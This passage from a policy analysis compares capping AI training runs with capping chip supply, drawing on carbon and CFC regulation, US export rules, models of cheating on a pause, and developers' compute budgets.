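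A spending threshold would also be a poor way to decide who must obey a low cap. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million at the earlier example's rate. A company could do a hundred such runs in a year for about $200 million, well below the $1 billion threshold. That threshold makes sense for the American law Ball and Ramakrishnan have in mind, which would cover five to ten firms. A treaty meant to stop anyone in the world, including government laboratories, from training a dangerous model would have to cover much smaller projects.

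### A growing stock of chips

A cap on training runs lets chip makers keep selling, so the world's computing power will probably grow each year the cap lasts. That growth would let anyone who later breaks the cap move faster.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this danger as a criticism of Plan A, which would pause progress in AI software from about 2030 while the stock of chips kept growing. Forethought estimates that the stock would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The fear is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems quickly build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make such an explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than in 2030 if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Progress that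 would have taken a year could take two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040.

A run cap could have the same problem or a worse one, because Plan A at least limits chip production. The draft treaty handles software better than Plan A does. Plan A would let companies develop and publish new methods and then forbid the most dangerous ones, so a country that broke the deal could use all the forbidden ones at once. The treaty's research ban should leave fewer such methods available.

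How much the extra speed matters depends on what would happen otherwise. Forethought concedes that it hardly matters to someone who is 99 per cent sure that an intelligence explosion would kill everyone. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented the explosion, building up a huge stock could create a new danger.

The build-up of compute could also weaken an agreement while everyone is still obeying it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have both paused, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's paused models. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a follower that waited a year before cheating would need only 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice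 cheating and respond, even though neither country's models have improved.

Gan then asks how long inspections could deter cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if they race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If *p* is the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time, after which the countries race, cheating does not pay as long as

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1.0 × *p* ≤ 2.5.

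So *p* must be at least 32 per cent. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will spend no more than that on inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, this pays for inspections that would take 18 months on average to catch a cheat. Those inspections would have a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat within 6.9 months, but after 18.9 months of the pause a follower could catch up in less time than that. From then on, the inspections needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

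The 18.9 months is an illustrative figure, not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections as examples, and took the six-month gap and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The example also assumes that the leader can restart immediately, that its own opportunity to cheat doesn't change, and that being overtaken even temporarily would be decisive. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if they cost twice as much, it could never start. Gan also models a complete pause in capability research, while a run cap would allow smaller runs to continue.

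The shrinking warning time is more convincing than the date because it depends only on compute continuing to grow during the pause. If governments froze the amount of compute, the follower's catch-up time in the model would stop falling.

Supporters of a run cap could reply that declared data centres are easy to watch and, if necessary, to disable. Plan A relies on a similar threat, with each superpower's data centres placed where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because its rival would probably destroy its data centres in return, and a president might well prefer to join the race.

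Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and factories, as one commenter in the previous section proposed. They decided the extra warning time was not clearly worth losing the benefits of current AI, since they think inspections can work. Forethought leans towards halting hardware growth first and letting software improve slowly, even though it thinks adding compute is probably a safer way to make AI more capable. Governments could allow more chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres that companies had built.

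The draft treaty addresses this problem with an optional supplier cap. The United States and China could together limit how many AI chips factories make each year, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand modestly. A run cap that lasted only a year or two might not need this limit. But Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and it is hard to see how it would survive if chip production kept growing.

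## Administrative cost: who must be regulated and what must be measured

Either cap would need inspectors somewhere in the supply chain. Supporters of a supplier cap say it would need fewer, because only a few companies make AI chips. They borrow this argument from climate policy, where it is very strong.

### Two thousand suppliers or hundreds of millions of users

*An Evaluation of Cap-and-Trade Programs for Reducing U.S. Carbon Emissions* (Dinan, 2001), a Congressional Budget Office study, compared four possible carbon caps. A cap on fuel suppliers would have required fewer than 2,000 businesses to hold permits, including refineries, oil importers, gas pipelines and coal preparation plants. A cap on everyone who burned fuel would have covered about 380,000 industrial sites, millions of commercial buildings, and hundreds of millions of homes and cars.

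*Assessing the Options for Designing a Mandatory U.S. Greenhouse Gas Reduction Program* (Nordhaus and Danish 2005) gives the same figure for suppliers and adds that the federal acid rain programme already regulated about as many facilities. Both this figure and Dinan's rely on a 1998 estimate from the Center for Clean Air Policy, so neither independently confirms the other. The argument would still hold if that estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

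A regulator could shorten the list of fuel users by covering only power stations, but it would then reach only about 40 per cent of emissions, and some factories would start generating their own electricity. Nordhaus and Danish also describe a mixed system, which would regulate power stations directly and cover other fuel use through suppliers. One version involved 8,400 facilities. Under this system, a refinery would need permits for fuel it sold to a haulier but not for fuel it sold to a power station, so power stations would get cheaper fuel and could profit by reselling it. If a chip cap exempted hospitals, they could do the same with chips.

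Nordhaus and Danish say that administrative cost depends on how many firms a programme regulates, whether the data already exist, and how complicated the rules are. For carbon, the cost depends almost entirely on the number of firms.

### A supplier cap that worked

Governments have run a supplier cap before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to limit their production and imports of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known were CFCs, used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam.

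The US Environmental Protection Agency gave tradable allowances for CFCs to eight producers and about twenty importers, based on their past market shares. It did not regulate the many thousands of businesses that used the chemicals, which instead faced rising prices. The agency ran the system with four staff, and had expected to need 33 to regulate the users. Almost all American production of CFCs had stopped by the start of 1996. Congress later told the agency to use the same method for HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs.

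Nordhaus and Danish explain that gases such as HFCs are easy to cap because a few large firms make them and already measure their output because they sell it. Nitrous oxide from factories is harder to cap, since it is a by-product that most companies had no reason to measure. AI chips are like HFCs, as Nvidia has to know how many it has sold to invoice its customers.

The comparison with CFCs somewhat understates the difficulty of a chip cap. Some CFC producers, including DuPont, had a reason to accept the limit because they expected to sell the substitutes, whereas a chip maker would have no obvious substitute to sell. Chips also last for years, so a regulator that wanted to cap the total stock, and not just annual production, would have to track chips after they are sold.

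### When developers are also few

A regulator overseeing the makers of advanced AI chips might have to deal with about twenty firms, allowing for smaller designers. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and Huawei design the chips. TSMC manufactures most of them, and Samsung, Intel and SMIC manufacture some. Three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory.

There are more cloud providers than chip suppliers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) names nine companies as the most notable operators of very large data centres, and also covers smaller providers such as CoreWeave and Lambda. A cap on installed capacity would have to include these smaller firms, or customers would move to them.

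There are also few leading developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected their proposed law to cover five to ten of them. If a regulator had to watch only these companies, a run cap would involve no more parties than a supplier cap. The carbon argument, which depends on there being only thousands of suppliers but hundreds of millions of users, would then not apply.

A run cap would have to cover more companies than those that now do the largest runs. With a reporting threshold, a regulator deals with the companies that exceed it, but nobody may lawfully exceed a cap, so the regulator has to watch everyone who could. The number it has to watch depends on where the cap is set. The figures below assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, as in the earlier example, and rents for $3 an hour.

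| Run cap | Chips needed to reach it in one year | Cost of renting them |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | $2.1 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | $210 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 790 | $21 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79 | $2.1 million |

Very few companies could break Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP. At the draft treaty's 10^24, the possible violators include many universities, most large companies and a fair number of rich individuals. The treaty deals with this by requiring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to be at a declared site, which lets inspectors focus on known, fixed locations. A lower run cap therefore costs more to administer, and the people most worried about AI tend to want a low one.

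A fixed cap also becomes more expensive to administer as chips get cheaper, because many more companies can afford large training runs. If the price of computing power falls by 30 per cent a year, as Alexander estimates, the $210 million run in the table will cost about $35 million in five years.

Forecasts for existing thresholds show a similar trend. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. It also forecasts that a threshold covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a threshold works for a reporting duty because it rises as the largest runs grow, but it doesn't work for a cap, which is meant to stop that growth.

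The number of chip makers should rise more slowly, because a factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. But a supplier cap would raise chip prices, which would give companies outside the cap more reason to build a factory.

Having so few suppliers also creates a risk that one of them might control the market for permits. Nordhaus and Danish thought this highly unlikely for carbon, partly because oil accounts for less than half of emissions from fossil fuels. That is less reassuring for chips, because Nvidia has a much bigger share of its market than any oil company. But their other solution would still work, since a government can auction permits or give them to someone other than the dominant supplier.

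### What a chip maker would report

A chip maker could report its output by multiplying the number of chips it has sold of each model by that model's speed. American export rules already use a suitable unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The regulator needs to check the TPP once for each model.

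Two chips with the same TPP can differ in usefulness, because a fast chip sits idle much of the time if its memory is slow. BIS's January 2026 rule on sales to China therefore limits both TPP and memory bandwidth. The exporter must have an independent American laboratory confirm the specifications, but the laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

BIS expected the January rule to add 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, though at its own estimate of 29.7 minutes per form, the total should be nearly 50 hours. Both figures are tiny, but neither includes the cost of the laboratory tests or the time exporters and their customers spend collecting the information.

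A cap on the total stock of chips would require sales figures and reports of which chips had failed or been scrapped. Owners could be tempted to report a working chip as failed if that freed up a permit. A cap on annual production avoids this problem.

### What counts as part of a run

The simplest run to measure is pre-training, in which a developer trains a new model on a very large body of text. For most current models, a standard estimate is

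training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

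One can also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, that comes to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth more than the first estimate. DeepSeek's chips probably ran more slowly than the example assumes.

The European Commission accepts both methods in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, and asks developers for an estimate they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. This margin is reasonable for a threshold, where a small error means a developer takes on some duties slightly too early or too late, but it would cause trouble under a cap. A developer that reported 8 × 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^26, so with a cap of 10^26 it would have to stop at about 7.7 × 10^25 to be sure of complying. The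 regulator would have to prove a violation with the same imprecise figures.

Pre-training is also only part of the total. The EU's AI Act counts all the computation intended to improve a model before its release, including later training and the production of synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. A developer that buys synthetic data from another company may not know how much computation went into producing it.

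Modified models are harder still. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third as much compute as the original. If a regulator applied that rule to a cap of 10^26 FLOP, one company could train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another could add 2.5 × 10^25. The finished model would exceed the cap, although neither company had done so alone. To prevent this, the regulator would have to record every model's ancestry and add up the compute at each step, including steps taken abroad or by people who had downloaded the weights. The draft treaty's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training makes this less necessary by keeping each addition small, but many additions could still add up.

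A chip maker's report involves none of these questions. The permit covers the chip, whether it is generating synthetic data or training a model. Compliance with a supplier cap is therefore clearly easier to measure, and unlike the advantage of having fewer parties to regulate, this one does not depend on how high the run cap is.

### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud providers could do some of the measuring for a run cap. Heim and colleagues point out that governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities, and banks keep customer records and report suspicious payments.

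A provider's billing records show which chips a customer has rented and for how long. Heim and colleagues say customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to falsify. Providers also collect data on power use and traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. From these data they can probably tell whether a large job is pre-training or inference and estimate how much compute it has used. They normally can't see the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues hope that special hardware will eventually let customers prove facts about their code without revealing it.

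A cloud provider could clear most customers from billing records alone, without knowing what they were running. At the 16-bit precision long used for training, an H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 28 million chip-hours. A customer billed for fewer chip-hours cannot have broken a cap of 10^26 FLOP on those chips at that precision. A provider could also act before a customer broke the cap, since it can cut off access at any time.

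However, a developer can rent compute from several providers, none of which would see the whole run. The regulator would have to collect and match their records, which would work only if the providers had verified their customers' identities. Heim and colleagues think such checks are feasible for the few customers that rent at this scale, but warn that a well-funded customer determined to hide its identity might require something closer to an intelligence investigation.

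Newer training methods also blur the distinction between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model typically produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work is inference. A provider that saw many chips producing answers might not know whether the answers were for customers or for the next round of training. Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognise large-scale pre-training and large-scale inference, but they wrote in early 2024, before OpenAI released o1.

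The biggest difficulty comes when a developer trains models on its own chips, as Google and Meta do in their data centres. Heim and colleagues would treat such a company as its own compute provider, with the same duties, so that it couldn't escape the rules by describing its usage as internal. But the company would then be keeping records on itself. A cloud bill is reliable partly because the customer will complain if it is too high and the provider will lose money if it is too low. Nobody has a similar reason to check a developer's internal figures, so a regulator would need its own inspectors or meters in the data centre.

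Developers that own their chips are less of a problem for a supplier cap. Google designs its own chips but depends on outside factories to make them, and the regulator could count the chips there.

### Smuggled chips and hidden runs

Smuggling is the usual objection to chip controls, and it is a real problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of about 140,000.

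Smuggling undermines a cap on chip production less than it undermines an export ban. If the regulator counts chips at the factory, a smuggled chip is already in the total. It may end up in the wrong country, which matters a great deal to a government trying to stay ahead of a rival, but smuggling it doesn't give the world more computing power than the cap allows.

A factory outside the cap is a more serious problem. CFC smuggling became common in the 1990s largely because some countries could still legally make the chemicals after richer countries had stopped. For chips, the obvious examples are Huawei and SMIC, which could openly make as many chips as they were able to if China did not join the agreement. They cannot easily replace TSMC for now, but a supplier cap that left them out would raise the prices they could charge and give them a reason to catch up.

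A developer could also evade a run cap by dividing a run among several providers or companies, describing it as something else, or doing it in a country with weaker rules. Heim and colleagues say that customers could probably alter a job to make it harder to recognise, though it would then run less efficiently. A developer that owns its chips could choose not to report the run.

A training run is much easier to hide than a chip factory. Missing one run also does more harm than missing a few chip shipments, at least if supporters of a run cap are right about the danger, because that run could produce a dangerous model. A thousand extra chips make little difference to a cap on millions, so a regulator can miss a few shipments and still achieve most of what it wanted.

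This defence of the supplier cap is incomplete, because chips that escape the count could end up in one place. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which means they would miss 150,000 out of every 10 million. If one group controlled all 150,000, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days at the rate used in the earlier example.

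### The quotas of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is the closest the United States has come to running a supplier cap. BIS divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could have bought nearly as many chips as they liked, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could have bought almost none. Each of the remaining countries, well over a hundred, would have had a quota of 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) until the end of 2027. A government could have doubled its quota by signing an agreement with the United States.

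The quota had several exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards it. A company based in a middle country could apply for approved status and buy up to about 320,000 H100s for data centres in a single country if it met security conditions. Large American cloud companies could also get approval, but had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group of allies.

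BIS would therefore have had to keep a running total for each country. Sellers would have had to keep small orders below the yearly limit for each buyer, which is difficult when a buyer may also be ordering from other sellers. Cloud companies would have had to calculate the share of their computing power in each country, and recalculate it as they built data centres. A company could have broken the 7 per cent limit without buying any chips, by closing a data centre in another country.

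Industry and American allies protested against the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia complained that its more than 200 pages had been drafted in secret. Several governments resented being in the middle group, especially as only some European Union members were in it. In May 2025, two days before most of the duties were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would burden companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries. In November 2026 BIS removed most of what remained, including the small-order exemption and the approved status for data centres, according to Holland & Knight.

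The quotas never took effect, so nobody knows how much they would have cost to run. Their design shows that counting chips would have been the easy part, and that the complications would have come from deciding which country and company each chip belonged to. A cap on worldwide production would not require those decisions.

An international supplier cap would probably require regulators to track where chips go and who uses them. Under Plan A, each country would have a share of the total, so someone would have to check that chips made in Taiwan and sold to an American company had not gone to a data centre in a third country on that country's behalf. An agreement between two superpowers could be simpler than a system with well over a hundred quotas, but it would still require more than counting chips as they leave the factory.

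### Counting under the 2026 export rules

The export rules of 2026 have no country quotas, but the January rule contains one limit on volume, for sales of certain older chips to China and Macau. For each chip, an exporter may send there no more than half the computing power it has supplied to American customers. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the American total starts from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States.

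If an exporter had sold a million of these chips to American customers, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. The limit grows with the market, so another 100,000 American sales would raise it by 50,000. BIS can still refuse a licence for a number below the limit. The limit is easy to calculate because the exporter already has both sales figures, and it has to tell BIS how many chips it has shipped to American customers when it applies. These figures are much of the information a regulator would need for a real supplier cap, though they cover only the chips in the application.

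The November rule is much harder to follow. It requires a licence when a data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China and certain other countries. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that exporters already needed licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They must now also find out whom a data centre serves, wherever the data centre is. According to National Law Review, BIS expects an exporter to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them.

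Law firms differ on what happens if the data centre won't answer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that BIS will presume the exporter knew of a forbidden use. National Law Review describes the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Either way, a chip seller needs information that only its customer has about companies the seller may never have dealt with.

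The duties continue after the sale. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit needs permission for chips it already has. A company with several sites may have to count them together towards the limit, and Morrison Foerster suggest that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. Commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, are exempt, so an operator may have to know what a customer uses the computing power for, as well as who owns the customer.

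BIS may not have clear authority for all this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had earlier supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

The November rule still places its duties on suppliers, and there are few of them at the top of the chain. But its limit depends on who uses the chips, so those suppliers have to collect much of the information that a regulator would otherwise have to get from the users. A supplier cap stays easier to administer than a cap on training runs only if the government is willing to limit the total and let the market decide who gets the chips, and governments have so far cared a good deal about who gets them.

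## Cost-efficiency: what each cap gives up for the risk it removes

The main loss from a compute cap is the work that people would have done with the compute, much of which is harmless or valuable. That loss can be large relative to the risk removed, even if the cap is cheap to administer. On this measure, the better cap prevents less of that work for the same reduction in risk.

Compute is an input, like fuel, and economists have studied the same problem for pollution, where a government can limit either the harm or an input that leads to it.

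### Why it is usually cheapest to regulate the harm

Mansur starts with a firm that burns fuel. The firm can reduce its carbon emissions by producing less, by switching to a fuel with less carbon, or by removing some of the carbon before it leaves the chimney. In the notation used earlier, the firm's emissions are *F* × *r* × *q*, and these three options lower *q*, *F* and *r* respectively.

Suppose the government charges *t* dollars for each tonne that leaves the chimney. The firm's bill is then *t* × *F* × *r* × *q*, so it saves money by lowering *F*, *r* or *q*. It will keep lowering each one until avoiding another tonne would cost more than *t*. Every other firm faces the same charge and stops at the same point, so no other way of dividing the reductions would achieve the same total for less.

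If the government instead charges for the carbon in the fuel, the bill becomes *t* × *F* × *q*, which no longer depends on *r*. A firm that cleaned its smoke would pay for the equipment without lowering its bill. To achieve the same reduction, firms have to cut production and switch fuels more than they otherwise would, and each further step costs more.

For example, suppose a firm must cut its emissions by 100 tonnes and can either switch fuels or clean its smoke. With each method, the cost of an additional tonne rises steadily from almost nothing for the first to $100 for the hundredth. Cutting 50 tonnes by each method costs $2,500 in total. If the rule rewards only fuel switching, the firm cuts all 100 tonnes that way and spends $5,000.

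Mansur's real example is acid rain. The United States began a programme in 1990 that regulated sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, and many stations installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. If the government had instead regulated the sulphur in coal, power stations would have had a reason to buy low-sulphur coal but no reason to install scrubbers. Mansur thinks regulating the coal might have been quite costly.

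### When it is cheaper to regulate the input

Mansur then gives several reasons why regulating at the source of pollution may not work out cheapest after all.

One consideration is the cost of monitoring. If each regulated party costs the same to monitor, regulating polluters rather than their suppliers is worthwhile only if the additional ways of cutting pollution save more than the extra monitoring costs. For petrol, refineries are the obvious choice, because there are far fewer of them than cars and drivers can do very little to remove carbon dioxide from their exhaust. As the previous section explained, AI has no such gap in numbers between suppliers and leading developers, though there would be a gap if the run cap were low enough to cover many more developers.

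Caps can also cause leakage, which happens when regulation raises a price and firms outside its reach produce more. The damage depends on how easily those firms can expand, so a regulator should prefer to cap the link in the supply chain where they would find it hardest. For AI that is probably the chip factory, at least for some years, since a new factory takes years to build, while a developer can rent chips in another country within weeks. *Vertical Targeting* (Mansur, 2010) adds that limits on production work better for a country that exports more than it imports. An American limit on what Nvidia may sell would also affect its foreign customers, whereas a limit on what American data centres may install would not.

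Some leakage changes only who buys what. If a state limits the carbon in the electricity its retailers buy, generators can sell their clean power there and their dirty power elsewhere. Similarly, if a country capped training runs, developers could train their models abroad and still serve their customers from that country's data centres.

Mansur's last reason for caution is offsets, which are credits for reducing harm in ways the main rule doesn't cover. A government that charges for the carbon in fuel could give credits to firms that clean their smoke. It would have to estimate what each firm would have emitted without the credits. Suppose a factory would have emitted 100 tonnes, but the regulator estimates 120. The factory cuts its emissions to 90 and gets credits for 30 tonnes, which it sells to firms that then emit 30 tonnes more. Total emissions rise by 20 tonnes. At a carbon price of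 $50, the factory earns $1,500 from the credits, so it would profit even after spending $1,200 on equipment that avoids only $500 of damage. Firms whose emissions the regulator has overestimated are also the most eager to join.

A supplier cap with refunds for harmless uses could go wrong in the same way. A company that had always planned to use its chips for weather forecasting would apply first, and the refund would put more chips on the market without making anyone's use of them safer.

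### Is compute more like carbon or sulphur?

Williams (2012), in *Comment on "Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy"*, agrees with Mansur's model but complains that Mansur says too little about what it implies for climate policy. Williams thinks the case for regulating fuel suppliers is clear for greenhouse gases, because carbon capture is not economically viable. Emissions are therefore proportional to fuel use, and a limit on fuel gives up almost nothing compared with a limit on emissions. A limit on fuel also covers far fewer companies, which makes it substantially cheaper.

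Williams also raises a political issue that Mansur leaves out. Governments often exempt powerful industries or sympathetic groups from environmental rules, and these exemptions tend to be wasteful. Owners of older cars, for instance, often escape emissions rules, but they would be much harder to exempt from a limit at the refinery because they buy the same petrol as everyone else.

This second argument applies well to AI. A government could exempt a favoured developer or its own military laboratories from a run cap with a single clause. Under a supplier cap, it would have to find permits for them, leaving fewer for everyone else, who would then have a reason to object.

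The first argument applies poorly to compute. A litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon whoever burns it, but a chip can help train the most capable model yet or translate restaurant menus, and it may do the same number of operations per hour either way. If some uses of compute are much more dangerous than others, a limit on total compute could needlessly block many of the safer ones.

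### Adding up risk by use

Let *X*ⱼ be the amount of compute in use *j*, and *r*ⱼ the risk from each unit of compute in that use. Then

total risk = the sum over all uses *j* of *r*ⱼ × *X*ⱼ.

Charging for each unit of compute in proportion to the *r*ⱼ of its use would reduce this total with the least loss of value. If a unit of compute in large training runs were ten times as risky as a unit spent serving customers, the charge on it should be ten times as high. Users would then give up the compute that was worth least relative to its risk.

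A supplier cap raises the price of every unit of compute by the same amount, so users give up the uses they value least, whether or not those uses are dangerous. This reduces risk at the lowest cost only if every use is equally risky. A run cap allows training runs up to the limit and bans larger ones, so it comes close to the lowest cost only if nearly all the risk comes from very large runs.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a leading developer uses 50 of these for capability research (making models more capable), 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. Suppose also that its largest training run takes 10 of the 50 capability research units.

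The government can impose either a supplier cap that leaves the developer with 80 units of compute or a run cap that limits each training run to 5 units. The supplier cap's effect depends on what the developer gives up. The developer might take all 20 lost units from customers or cut every use by a fifth. Under the run cap, we assume the developer moves the 5 freed units into smaller experiments.

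The table sets total risk without a cap at 10 and shows what remains under three assumptions about where the risk comes from.

| Source of the risk | Supplier cap, customers lose 20 units | Supplier cap, every use falls by a fifth | Run cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run only | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| All capability research equally | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Running models for customers | 5.6 | 8 | 10 |

If the largest run is the only danger, the run cap is clearly better. It halves the risk and customers lose nothing, while the supplier cap takes away 20 units and may not reduce the risk at all. But if all capability research is equally dangerous, the run cap achieves nothing, because the developer does the same amount of research in smaller pieces. The run cap also achieves nothing if the danger comes from running many copies of a model, and it would slightly increase the risk if the developer gave the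 5 freed units to customers.

The truth could easily lie between the first two rows. Suppose that all capability research carries some risk, nothing else does, and a unit of compute in the largest run is riskier than one in a smaller experiment. The run cap then removes more risk than the supplier cap's even one-fifth cut only if the largest run is more than about 4.3 times as risky per unit as the smaller experiments. But the run cap affects only 5 units of compute, while the supplier cap removes 20, so the run cap removes more risk per unit affected once the largest run is about 1.6 times as risky.

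If large runs are twice as dangerous as small experiments, a run cap removes a lot of risk for what it gives up, but fairly little risk in total. A lower cap would remove more, though developers would then move even more compute into experiments. Lowering the cap stops helping once the largest run is no bigger than the others.

Nobody has measured *r*ⱼ for any of these uses. The formula assumes that doubling the compute in a use doubles its risk, which is probably wrong for a training run that takes a model past some dangerous level of ability. It also treats a year's delay as a year's reduction in risk. Gan's model separates the monthly danger of having a capable model in use from the danger that comes with each gain in capability. If most of the danger comes with the gains, slower research only postpones it, unless people use the extra time to make later models safer.

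### How developers divide their compute

Gan assumes a 50/5/45 split, which is fairly close to the available figures. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, about a 60/40 split. Gan cites other Epoch estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

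Anthropic has since published accounts ahead of a planned stock market listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of this, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier. Serving free users took up to another 7 per cent, and training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models took at least 66 per cent.

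Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 per cent of its research compute went to safety. The estimate is based on rough labels for a single week in 2026.

These figures are in dollars, so they only approximate the number of operations. They also don't show the size of the largest run, which matters most for a run cap. The best evidence on that is an Epoch AI analysis, cited by Gan, which found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If that is typical, a run cap leaves most research compute unrestricted, and the case for the cap depends heavily on the largest runs being much more dangerous than the rest.

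Anthropic's accounts also suggest that customers would lose out first under a supplier cap. The company says its customers want more compute than it can provide. In the first half of 2026, it earned nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers, yet it gave them a smaller share of its compute than before. Gan concludes that Anthropic values an extra unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers. A developer with that preference would probably cut customers' compute before its research compute, as in the table's first column, where the risk from research stays the same.

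This evidence is suggestive at best. Anthropic's total spending on compute nearly quadrupled over the year, so it could give customers a smaller share of its compute and still serve far more of them. An actual cut in compute might lead to different choices, because revenue pays for research. However, Gan cites estimates that customers' use falls by slightly more than 1 per cent when the price of a model's output rises by 1 per cent.

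A worldwide supplier cap would also affect many companies that don't develop leading models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. Cutting the world's stock by a fifth would remove 4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than OpenAI's 2 to 3 million. If leading developers outbid everyone else, they might not lose any chips until the cap was much tighter than that.

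### What trading adds

Permit trading reduces the economic loss from a supplier cap. Without it, a regulator might order every company to cut its compute by a fifth, including companies that would lose a great deal. With trading, the users who value compute least give it up.

Trading makes a given cut in compute cheaper, but the cut may remove less risk, because trading does nothing to direct it towards dangerous uses and could direct it away from them. In the table, an order to cut every use by a fifth reduces the risk from capability research from 10 to 8. If developers can instead buy permits from users with less money, capability research might not shrink at all.

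One answer is to require more permits for riskier uses. If a chip in capability research needed two permits and a chip serving customers needed one, developers would have a reason to move chips out of research. But someone would have to set the ratio and check what each chip was doing, so the cap would lose much of its administrative advantage.

Trading allowances makes little sense under a run cap. If each developer may do a run of up to 5 units, one that bought another's allowance could do a run of 10, which the cap is meant to prevent. A developer that would gain enormously from a slightly larger run therefore has to stop at the same point as one that would gain almost nothing.

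### Who gains from scarcity

The scarcity rent from a supplier cap moves money from one group to another, so society loses only the work that the cap prevents.

The rent from permits can be much larger than the loss from forgone compute. Suppose a cap reduces compute from 100 units to 80 and a permit costs $10,000 per unit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the 20 lost units would have been worth an average of $5,000 more than they cost, for a total loss of $100,000. The permits for the remaining 80 units are worth $800,000, so companies will probably lobby harder over who gets the permits than over the size of the cap.

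Owners of existing chips would also gain. In the earlier example, buyers would pay $60,000 more for a chip than it cost to supply. A chip already in a data centre does the same work as a new one, so its value would rise. If all 20 million H100-equivalents gained $60,000, their owners would be $1.2 trillion richer. The actual gain would be smaller because older chips have fewer years left, but an auction of permits for new chips would collect none of it.

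A run cap creates no shortage of chips and might make them cheaper. It would benefit developers that had already trained models above the limit, because no competitor could lawfully train a similar one. Those developers could charge more for access, and a government could not easily auction this advantage as it could chip permits. The advantage would be smaller under a cap as low as the draft treaty's, since anyone can already download many models above that limit.

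### Capping only the use of models

Bornstein and Bedi propose limiting the electricity that companies use to run models for consumers, without restricting training. This is nearly the opposite of a cap on training runs. They think a cap on all FLOP would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for advanced research.

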